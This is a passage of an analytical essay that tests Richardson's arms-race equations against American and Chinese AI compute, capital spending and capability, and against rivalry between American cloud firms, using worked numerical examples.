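Horinger is closer to Colossus 2 in power than in compute, because Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 megawatts in operation, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946 for Colossus 2, so Horinger has 18% as much power. Measuring by power also changes which site is the largest, since an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle draws 1,037 megawatts.

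Chips are much easier to hide than buildings. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, nearly nine times the power in use at Horinger, ended up in China despite American restrictions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia alone. Estimates based on Huawei's sales would miss all of these chips.

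The location of chips is an imperfect guide to who benefits from them. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. An analyst who counts those chips as American arms is right about who owns them but overlooks that they also run Chinese AI.

Most estimates still give the United States a large lead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

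The gap in new production is much larger. Hudson Institute cites an estimate that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and finds a ratio of roughly 25 to one. If each country used only its own chips, the ratio between their stocks would move towards these figures. But China also imports chips, legally and illegally, so the production figures overstate how fast it is falling behind.

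### Compute for the largest models

A national total may matter less than the compute one developer can use on one model. Training compute, the number of calculations used to make a model, is a flow over the months of the training run, although the size of the largest run so far behaves like a stock that can only rise. The head of a lab decides how much to use, and rivals mostly have to guess because leading labs rarely publish the figure.

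Estimates of how much compute each developer controls are a rough substitute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's at barely 1%. These are older figures, and Google does not use all of its share for AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, far less than the ninefold gap between the two countries. Because research does not speed up in proportion to compute, he thinks this might make the American lab's research only 1.9 times as fast.

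Labs also divide their compute between research and serving customers, and can change the division without buying anything. Suppose China has 100 units and the United States 900, and each puts 50 into research. They are then equal in research, while the United States has 17 times as much left for everything else. If China moves another 30 units into research, it takes a clear lead there without adding to its stock, so a rival watching satellite images would see no change.

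### Capability

The spending is meant to increase capability. Capability resembles a stock, but no one can simply order more of it, since a lab may double its budget and get a disappointing model. Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders know little about unreleased ones.

By this measure the two countries are close. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. CryptoRank (2026) reports figures from Stanford's AI Index, which uses scores from Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. In March 2026 the best American model's Arena score was 39 points, or 2.7%, above that of the best Chinese model.

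The percentage means little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was over 300 points, which means people preferred the American model's answer at least 85% of the time.

An arbitrary zero affects only the grievance terms in Richardson's equations. If a new scale adds 1,000 points to both rivals' scores, the reaction and fatigue coefficients stay the same. Stretching the scale is more serious. Many tests have a maximum score of 100%, so the scores of two rivals that keep improving will level off near it and look like a race that has settled.

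Copying can also make the reaction coefficient misleading. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If Chinese labs do this with American models, every American advance makes the next Chinese one easier. Chinese capability would then rise with American capability, and a regression would give a positive reaction coefficient even if nobody in China had changed their plans in response.

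A single score may also miss what a country is trying to do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete in other kinds of progress.

| Measure | What the figures compare | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (Brookings) | Four US firms and Alibaba, per year | About 37 to 1 |
| Chip production in 2026 (Hudson Institute) | The United States and Huawei | 43–111 to 1 |
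| Installed compute (Parrack; Freedom Frequency) | The two countries | 7–9 to 1 |
| Compute at one site (Cottier and Bye) | Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 to 1 |
| Compute of one lab (Parrack) | A leading lab in each country | About 3.5 to 1 |
| Capability (Freedom Frequency) | The best models | 6–9 months |

Installed compute is probably the best of these for Richardson's purposes, because it is a quantity that each side builds up deliberately and the other can estimate at least roughly. But it is a poor guide to capability, and a government that cares about capability may look only at the last row of the table.

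### The falling cost of a given capability

Capability and spending can diverge so far partly because AI of a given standard keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

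Suppose a government spends a constant $1 billion a year on running AI models. If the price of an answer of a given quality falls 13-fold each year, that budget buys 13 times as many answers after one year and 169 times as many after two. The government has stopped arming if x is its budget, but its armament is growing 13-fold a year if x is the amount of work its AI can do. The opposite happened in 1976, when the CIA doubled its estimate of what Soviet forces cost but hardly changed its estimate of how many weapons they had.

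The fall in cost also helps a follower. If the cost of a given level falls 13-fold a year, a country nine months behind can run models of that level for about a seventh of what the leader first paid. The saving may be even larger, because Roodman and Bye find that costs fall fastest just after someone first reaches a level. This may partly explain why Chinese models trail by only months despite using much less compute. It can't be the full explanation, because these are the costs of running a model, and the follower still has to train one.

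Other ways of measuring give much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices for AI services. Tracking each model's price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a decline of about 10% a year. Adjusting for the quality of the models on sale gives a decline of about 52% a year, which roughly halves the price. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and customers pay for all of that text.

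Roodman and Bye describe a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which most buyers probably don't do. Roodman and Bye also accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu's index is fragile as well, since leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changes its yearly rate by two-thirds. An analyst who wanted to convert budgets into capability would have to assume that the exchange rate between them changes by anywhere from nothing to 13-fold a year, and that choice could easily outweigh any reaction the equations were meant to detect.

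### States, firms or groups of firms

Richardson had to decide who the rivals were before he could test his equations. Pooling France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary gave him a close fit but hid how each alliance behaved separately. The membership of each side was also debatable, since he left out Britain and Germany's formal ally, Italy.

People who write about AI make similar choices. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic treats "democracies" as one side and China as the other. The company has an interest here because it competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls on their access to chips. The grouping also affects the ratio of compute between the two sides. If the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and nine times as much as China, China has about 8% and all other countries together have about 17%. Counting all the other countries as US allies would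 raise the ratio from nine to eleven.

Pooling companies by country raises a harder problem. Richardson assumed that allies do not react to each other's arms. That was reasonable for France and Russia but is much less so for Google and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers.

Suppose a country has n identical firms, each with a fatigue coefficient a and a reaction coefficient m towards every other firm at home. Adding their equations together gives a national total with a fatigue coefficient of

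a − (n − 1)m

If a is 0.5, m is 0.2 and there are four firms, the result is −0.1. The country's compute would appear to increase its own growth, and would keep growing even without a foreign rival. An analyst with only the national totals could easily mistake competition between American firms for a race with China, particularly if China's total was also rising.

Treating each firm as a separate rival avoids this, but the firms are not fully independent. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and that both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google also has its own lab, so it is helping to arm a competitor, which no country in Richardson's equations would do.

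Which actor to measure depends on the question. National totals make sense for estimating how much AI two countries could use in their economies or armies, whoever owns the chips. The size of the largest single project matters more for predicting who will build the most capable model, and a government could change that size quickly. Parrack considers whether China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If four equal labs with 25 units of compute each merged into one national project, the country would still have 100 units, but its largest project would grow from 25 to 100 with no new chips. The labs would also stop reacting to each other, which in the example above would raise the national fatigue coefficient from −0.1 to 0.5. The country's total compute might therefore grow more slowly after the merger, just as its rivals became more alarmed.

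## Does AI spending respond to a rival's?

The reaction coefficients, k and l, measure how much each country's AI plans depend on what its rival has. No published study seems to have estimated them for AI, but spending figures show how large they would have to be for reaction alone to explain the growth in spending.

### How strong the reaction would have to be

Suppose American spending grew only because of China's level of spending. The grievance term would be zero, and the yearly version of Richardson's first equation would become:

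increase in x = ky − ax

Fatigue can only slow growth, so k must be at least the yearly American increase divided by China's total.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion. The four firms spent $416.4 billion in 2025, according to the April instalment of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), so the midpoint of their plans is an increase of about $314 billion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that China's AI capital spending will rise 103% in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), which implies about $68 billion in 2025.

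Dividing 314 by 139 gives a k of at least 2.3. But American firms made most of their 2026 plans when they could know only China's 2025 figure of 68, and dividing by that gives 4.6. The table repeats this second calculation for the years before and after, and does the same for China. The 2024 totals are calculated backwards from 2025 growth rates. The last row uses Fitzgerald's guess of $1 trillion for the four American firms in 2027 and Rhodium Group's forecast of $193 billion for China.

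| Year | US increase ($bn) | China's total the year before ($bn) | Lowest k | China's increase ($bn) | US total the year before ($bn) | Lowest l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 165 | 51 | 3.2 | 17 | 251 | 0.07 |
| 2026 | 314 | 68 | 4.6 | 71 | 416 | 0.17 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 270 | 139 | 1.9 | 54 | 730 | 0.07 |

A k of 4.6 is not believable. It would mean that each dollar Chinese firms spent in 2025 led four American firms to raise their yearly spending by $4.60, and by the same amount again every year China stayed at that level. In Deger and Sen's estimates, a dollar of Indian military spending raised Pakistan's budget by about 8 cents. Including a fatigue coefficient of 0.2 raises k to 5.8. BOFIT (2026), a Finnish research institute, cites another estimate from Rhodium Group that puts American data-centre investment in 2025 at about ten times China's, which would require a k of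 about 7.5.

China's numbers are more plausible. A value between 0.07 and 0.17 is close to Pakistan's response to India, so Chinese firms could in principle be reacting only to American spending. But l should be constant, and here it more than doubles in 2026 and then falls back. Rhodium Group attributes the rise to chip supply, which has little to do with American budgets. Tencent's spending drifted down in 2025 because it could not get enough chips, while in 2026 Chinese factories produced more and access to Nvidia's H200 seemed to be easing.

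A dollar also buys more data centre in China than in the United States. Goldman Sachs, in a note in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, argues that the spending gap overstates the gap in capacity, both for this reason and because the Chinese state pays for part of the buildout. We can therefore repeat the calculation with stocks of capacity instead of spending. International Energy Agency figures in Caixin Global (2026) put American data centres at 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025, growing by about 14% a year, and Chinese ones at 28 gigawatts, growing by about 19%. At those rates, the United States would add about 7.3 gigawatts in the first year and China about 5.3, which makes k at least 0.26 and l at least 0.10.

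Both of those are believable, although the figures include non-AI data centres. Installed compute leads to the opposite conclusion. If the United States has nine times China's compute and its stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, as the world's has, it adds almost 21 times what China had at the start, and k would have to be about 21. The choice of measure therefore moves the lower limit on k from 0.26 to 21. Only the power figures are consistent with the United States purely reacting to China, and power is a poor guide to compute, as the Horinger site showed.

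None of this shows that k is zero. American firms might add 10 cents for every dollar of Chinese spending and $300 billion for other reasons. In that case, Chinese spending would account for about $7 billion of the increase in 2026, or 2%.

### China's plan of 2017

The best-known case of one government reacting to another in AI is the plan China's State Council issued on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) translates it in full into English. According to Axios (2017), the plan aimed to catch up with American AI research by 2020 and make China the world's leading centre for AI innovation by 2030.

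Observers at the time pointed to two American causes. One was a set of reports on AI from the Obama White House, the first published nine months before the plan. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) compared the documents and found that they shared broad goals and many detailed recommendations. The other was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go and beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls that match China's "Sputnik moment" and says it set off a rush in Beijing to catch up with American abilities.

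Two months is little time to write a national strategy, so the Ke Jie match probably added urgency to work that was already under way. AlphaGo's defeat of the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 fits the dates better. The White House reports are the most convincing of these causes because the plan's text closely resembles theirs.

It is less clear that spending responded. Axios noted that comprehensive spending figures did not exist, though it expected China to spend far more than the United States on AI research. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Investors were already enthusiastic too, and DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes their diaries filling up with chatbot start-ups. The government's plan brought ministries and local governments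 into work that companies had begun for their own reasons.

China was also reacting to a game of Go and a policy paper, neither of which is a level of armament. The Obama reports recommended more money for research, but China's planners could copy that recommendation whether or not Washington followed it, and Washington mostly didn't. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* reports experts' complaints, six months after the Chinese plan, that the Trump administration had done little to carry out its predecessor's proposals.

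### Commissions in Washington and the DeepSeek release

By 2024 American officials were often citing China. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that this view was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

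Talk of a race had more effect on rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements from both parties in Congress and finds that politicians who described a race with China then argued against restraints on American developers. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Such a response would be hard to detect with Richardson's equations. If the government makes data centres cheaper or quicker to build because it fears China, American spending rises, but a regression may attribute the rise to a lower fatigue coefficient and show no reaction to China.

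In 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act set aside about $50 billion in federal money for the semiconductor industry. Supporters cited China as one of the main reasons, alongside pandemic shortages and the country's dependence on factories in Taiwan. This is the strongest American example of spending in response to a rival, though the sum covers several years and four companies together now spend more than that in a month.

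The release of R1 by the Chinese lab DeepSeek on 20 January 2025 looks like a better test because it came as a surprise. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, apparently at a much lower cost. The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project for which they hope to raise $500 billion, according to the trade magazine R&D World. But they could not have arranged a project of that size in a day, and Microsoft had already announced $80 billion of data-centre spending on 3 January.

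It is also unclear whether R1 should have led American companies to spend more or less. Many investors took it to mean that good models would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. If American companies had agreed, they would have responded to the Chinese advance by spending less.

The yearly totals show no clear break after R1. The July instalment of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the four big firms' spending in 2023 at $155 billion. Their spending therefore grew by about 62% in 2024, before R1, and by about 66% in 2025. The slightly faster growth in 2025 could include a small reaction to R1, but it could also have many other causes.

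In China, Alibaba announced its three-year spending programme of 380 billion yuan in February 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. This time actual spending followed. But DeepSeek also competes with Alibaba, and its success showed Chinese customers that Chinese models were worth paying for. The date of the programme is consistent with a response to Stargate, to DeepSeek or to demand from those customers, and it may have been any of these.

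### Is it a reactive race?

Several writers see governments reacting to each other. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) lists Alibaba's programme, an $11 billion fund from a Chinese state bank, an $8 billion national AI fund and €20 billion for European "gigafactories", all within a year. It compares them to the Cold War nuclear buildup because countries are adding capacity without a clear idea of what it is for. The timing is suggestive, but AI was also improving quickly, so governments would have had reason to invest even without knowing each other's plans.

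*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, classifies the rivalry mainly as a "latent" arms race, in which countries compete for chips, computing power and skilled people more than for weapons. It also argues that calling AI an arms race helps bring one about, because the label shapes budgets and military planning. If so, each side is responding to what officials say about the rival, and k could rise without any change in what the rival has. The CIA's overestimates of Soviet growth may have had a similar effect.

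Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, takes the opposite view. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he rejected the idea of a spending race and pointed out that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks the two armed forces are in an "adoption competition", in which working out how to use the technology matters more than having it first or having the best of it, as it did with tanks and aircraft.

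The 1% figure shows that the Pentagon spends only a small share of its money on AI, but it is weaker evidence against Richardson's model, because his equations describe how spending changes. An AI budget that doubled every year in response to China would grow from 1% to only 4% of the total in two years, yet it would still be a textbook arms race. The figure also leaves out private spending. Scharre's point about adoption is a stronger objection, because if he is right, an army's armament is partly its skill in using AI, which neither side can count.

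Scharre does worry about a race in speed. If one side's weapons decide faster than people can, the other may have to hand its own decisions to machines, even if it would rather not. He quotes Bob Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. This is reaction in Richardson's sense, with x as the speed of decisions, and it could happen with hardly any change in budgets. Scharre expects it to take decades.

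Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fall between these positions. They accept that belief in the race has taken hold in the United States, but they don't think China yet seems bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They urge Washington not to provoke China. Their advice makes sense only if l is above zero, so that American efforts could draw China in. If k is above zero, the United States would be reacting to a Chinese project that hardly exists, which would be more like the missile gap of 1960.

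The clearest American response to China has been to reduce what China has, and Richardson's equations have no term for this. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened the rules in the next two years. In November 2026 it also restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. One could add a term −cy to China's equation, where c is the strictness of the controls. China's fatigue coefficient would then be b + c, and by Richardson's condition stricter controls would make the race more stable. But China has responded by building its own chips, which makes c smaller again. Rhodium Group expects state investment to stay focused on chips rather than on AI labs, and *Tencent, Alibaba,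 and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent may move as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. China is reacting here to an American policy, and would have done so even if the United States had not added any chips of its own.

### Rivalry between American firms

The calculation that gave an absurd reaction coefficient, k, for the two countries gives sensible values for firms. Amazon plans to spend about $85 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, and Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $282 billion in 2025. If Amazon were reacting only to those three, its k would have to be at least 0.30. The same calculation gives about 0.33 for Google, 0.20 for Meta and 0.17 for Microsoft. If each firm reacted to each of its three rivals with the average k of 0.25, the four firms' spending would level off only if their fatigue coefficient were above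 0.75.

So reaction between firms could explain the American boom, which reaction to China could not. Whether it does is another matter.

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of overinvesting. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) calls the cloud firms' spending partly defensive, because a firm that doesn't invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with AI labs. But a firm with no competitors can also underinvest, by having too few data centres for its customers, so Pichai's remark could reflect either concern.

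David Eiswert, of the investment manager T. Rowe Price, argues that heavy investment is the best choice for these firms whatever their competitors do. This implies a reaction coefficient of zero, even though it sounds like a description of an arms race. Suppose a firm can spend $100 billion or $150 billion. If its rival spends $100 billion, the larger budget wins customers and earns the firm an extra $10 billion. If its rival spends $150 billion, the larger budget saves it from losing $20 billion. The firm spends $150 billion in both cases. Its rival's spending affects how much money it makes but not how much it spends, so no regression could show a connection between the two firms' spending.

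The timing of announcements is weak evidence that firms follow each other's spending, because companies report their results at about the same time every quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all reported on the same day. Fortune (2026) describes how the three had raised their spending plans within about a week of each other at the start of the year. Amazon announced $200 billion a day after Alphabet announced nearly $185 billion, but Amazon did not choose its figure in that one day.

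Changes during the year provide a little more evidence. In April Google and Meta raised their spending plans for 2026, while Amazon kept its plan unchanged. In July Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion. This is consistent with a reaction delayed by three months, but Google also raised its plan again that July, so both may have been responding to the same orders. In October Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and none of the others followed with a cut.

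Firms can also choose not to follow their rivals. Yu and colleagues used company filings to score AI adoption, and Apple is the only one of the seven largest technology companies without the top score in every year since 2023. Apple faced the same rivals as the others and made a different choice, although the scores measure adoption rather than capital spending.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the closest thing to an econometric study of this rivalry, looks at model releases instead of budgets. It estimates how a developer's market share depends on its model's capability. When rivals are level, each has about 27% of the market. A developer that moves slightly ahead (0.3 standard deviations) gets 46%, and one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%. Because the gain is larger than the loss, an even chance of either gives an average share of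 30%, more than the 27% from staying level.

This counts against Richardson's equations. A firm in this position would rather jump ahead or drop back than keep pace, so there is no equilibrium in which all the firms smoothly match each other. According to the study, a firm that falls behind may also, in theory, invest more to catch up or invest less because the prize has shrunk. The same firm's k could therefore be positive in one year and negative in another. In the study's model of the release race, two firms take turns in the lead. Each releases a new AI model one or two months after the other when releases are cheap, and five or six months after when they are expensive. These intervals depend on the model's assumptions about costs and are not observations of real firms.

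### Customers and belief in the future

The firms mostly explain their spending by demand. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he expected the company's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and he called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Covering the same round of results, Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also reported strong demand alongside the enormous spending. Executives have good reason to cite demand, since shareholders would not be reassured to hear that a firm was spending because a rival was, but the cloud firms' sales are in fact growing.

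In Richardson's equations, demand belongs in the grievance term because it would push a firm to build even if its rivals had nothing. The belief that AI will be very valuable later belongs there too, since the mathematics is the same whether the term represents grievance or optimism. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) attributes the American boom to "animal spirits" among investors who will fund heavy losses in the hope of future breakthroughs.

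Sales of AI explain less of the spending in China. *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending. *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (金融界, 2026), a summary of research by the investment bank Jefferies, notes that Tencent and Alibaba can use the same chips to sell more advertising and improve their shopping recommendations, so they may recover some of the rest that way. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, links the increase at TikTok's owner partly to the rising cost of memory chips, which raises spending without adding compute.

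Richardson's equations also fit poorly if demand alone drives spending. If k is zero and the fatigue coefficient is 0.2, the four American firms' grievance term, g, must have been about $215 billion in 2025 and $397 billion in 2026, but Richardson's g is a constant. If g is allowed to grow with demand, the equations can fit almost any path of spending.

Demand can also come from rivalry. If Anthropic rents more compute from Amazon because OpenAI has just ordered more, Amazon sees a customer who wants more capacity and tells its shareholders so. A study of the cloud firms alone would count this reaction between the labs as demand.

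### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have to separate each side's reaction to its rival's spending from its response to demand, an identification problem that Richardson's graph could not solve either. It would need a measure of spending that is comparable across both sides, a record of each side's demand, and some years in which their spending levels diverged.

Even in company accounts, capital spending is a flawed measure of AI spending. In the second quarter of 2026 Tencent reported capital spending of about 59 billion yuan. That left out nearly half of the money, because Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related advance payments, which it recorded under operating cash flow. Chinese figures also vary sharply from quarter to quarter. In July 2026 the Caixin Global commentary described China's AI investment as sputtering. According to Jefferies, spending by Baidu,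 Alibaba and Tencent in the second quarter was 95% higher than in the first and 105% higher than a year earlier, yet over the last four quarters it grew by only 30%, against 76% for American cloud firms. A regression on such figures would mostly reflect the timing of chip deliveries.

There are also very few observations. If the boom began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, there are four yearly totals, for 2023 to 2026, and the last is partly a forecast. Four totals give three yearly increases, one fewer than Richardson had. An equation with a reaction coefficient, a fatigue coefficient and a grievance term can fit three increases exactly even if it is wrong.

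Quarterly figures are better but still too few. There are 14 quarterly changes from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. With 14 independent observations, a correlation has to be above 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher needs about 29 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and that many will not exist until the middle of 2030. These calculations do not include any control for demand.

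EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms’ Capital-Spending Index Nears 6,800 From Its 2011 Base* (2026) has a longer series, covering five American companies for 58 quarters from the end of 2011. But for most of that time they were building for ordinary cloud services and online shopping, so we shouldn't expect the reaction coefficient of 2013 to hold in 2026. Pooling the four largest firms turns 14 changes into 56, but it doesn't give four times the information, because their budgets rise together. In 2025 all four budgets grew by between 56% and 84%, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

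Studying a few well-chosen events might be more informative than running a long regression. Late deliveries lowered Microsoft's spending for reasons unrelated to its rivals' plans, so a researcher could check whether those rivals then slowed their own spending, provided they did not suffer the same delays. Amazon's $200 billion was well above analysts' forecasts. If rivals react to each other, they should raise their plans more after a surprise like that than after an announcement everyone expected. This is close to the test that McGinnis and Williams proposed for the superpowers.

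Jin and colleagues have done something similar for software. They counted how often developers made their own working copies of public code for language models in the weeks around major American policy events, such as new export controls. Copying rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. This is decent evidence that Chinese developers responded to American policy, but copying code costs almost nothing, so we can infer little about budgets from it.

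The restrictions of November 2026 offer another chance to test whether American spending responds to China's. If k were 4.6 and the new rules cut Chinese spending by $20 billion in 2027, the next American increase should be about $92 billion smaller than it would otherwise have been. However, Chinese companies seem to be moving their money to domestic chips instead of saving it, so their spending might not fall even as the compute it buys does. The test would then depend on whether American firms were watching Chinese spending or Chinese compute.

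## What holds spending back, and what happens when it pays for itself

A navy has to pay for its warships' crews, fuel and repairs every year, and the ships earn no income. Richardson's fatigue term, −ax, represents the burden of such costs as a drag on the growth of arms. The owner of a data centre can earn money by renting it out, so for AI even the sign of a is uncertain.

### From a drag to a ceiling

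The drag is a weak limit even for warships. In the runaway race from the earlier table, reaction grows faster than fatigue, so each country's arms would eventually cost more than everything it produces. William Caspary dealt with this in 1967 by making the equations nonlinear, so that growth slows as a country nears the most it can afford. A simple equation with this property, though not Caspary's own, is:

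dx/dt = (ky − ax + g)(1 − x/M)

Here M is the ceiling. If M is 200 for both countries, the race starts much as before, with 54 units each after five years instead of 65. After twenty years each has 173 units instead of 639, and the race settles only as both approach 200, the most they can spend.

A limit on one country's spending can be enough to hold back both. If the second country's ceiling is only 100, its spending stops there. The first country then stops at 140, well below its own ceiling of 200, because its rival can't spend any more.

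A ceiling also makes it harder to detect that countries are reacting to each other. Far below the ceiling, a country adds 12 more units a year if its rival has 20 extra units. At 190 units, it adds only 0.6 more in response to the same increase. A regression on years near the ceiling would find almost no reaction between two countries that had raced each other to reach it.

Researchers usually add national income to the equation, which lets richer countries spend more but doesn't stop arms from exceeding income. Håkan Wiberg's 1990 version, which Smith mentions, comes closer to a real ceiling because it assumes a fixed amount of resources. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, modelled arming as a decision about how to divide resources. They found that an equilibrium exists and that it's stable if each side chooses its best level of arms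 while taking the other's as given.

### Cash, lenders and shareholders

A company can spend no more than it earns plus what lenders and shareholders will add. Free cash flow is the cash left from its operations after capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026 it was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. Amazon's twelve-month total fell to minus $42.4 billion, from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. That total had turned negative in the second quarter for the first time since 2023, as Chang (2026) reported in *AI's payback math*.

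These firms are still raising their spending, although the cash from their businesses no longer covers it and they have to make up the difference with savings, borrowing or new shares. Fitzgerald calculates that the four big spenders' capital expenditure rose by 22% between the second and third quarters, and Amazon expects to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026. The ratings agency S&P Global expects six large firms, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only around 2029. Lenders would therefore have to keep lending for several years. Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*, reports that the research firm GlobalData has warned that the returns are still uncertain.

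Shareholders seem less patient. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in a day after its October results, their largest one-day fall since it went public, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Spending was only part of the reason. Advertising revenue was disappointing, and a $5.2 billion European Union fine accounts for more than half of the negative cash flow. Alphabet also kept its spending plan for the year unchanged.

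For an AI company, M rises with sales and confidence, and it could drop within days if confidence failed. A government's tax base seldom changes that quickly.

### Electricity and chips

Money can't always buy capacity. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and cooling. Running it costs about $0.2 million a year, including electricity, maintenance and networking. Even if all of that went on electricity and the price doubled, the increase would be only 3% of the lowest rent the owner could charge, $6.6 million a year. High electricity prices therefore do little to discourage building. A shortage of grid connections or power stations could hold it back, because a rack without power earns nothing.

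It is hard to tell how much electricity supply is limiting AI now. According to International Energy Agency figures, American data-centre capacity is growing far more slowly than the big firms' budgets, but firms are also putting more expensive equipment into each megawatt, which could explain part of the gap. In the clearest recent case of a physical limit, Microsoft cut its yearly spending plan in October because of late deliveries, but by only 3%.

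Chip supply works differently because rivals share it. Only a few manufacturers can make the most advanced chips, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose these manufacturers can make 100 units a year and two firms want them all. If one firm gets 60, the other gets 40, however strongly each reacts to its rival. A stronger reaction would raise the price of chips but not the number made. A regression might give a negative reaction coefficient, because every chip one firm buys is unavailable to the other.

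A higher chip price does not necessarily lower spending either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute at a given price and compete for a prize, with performance rising more slowly than compute. The simplest version leaves out the risk of disaster, which is the paper's main subject, and has two identical developers whose performance rises with the square root of compute. Each spends an eighth of the prize's value, whatever compute costs. If the price of chips doubles, each developer buys half as many and spends the same amount. The value of the prize sets the limit on spending, and estimates of what advanced AI is worth vary enormously.

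### How long a chip lasts

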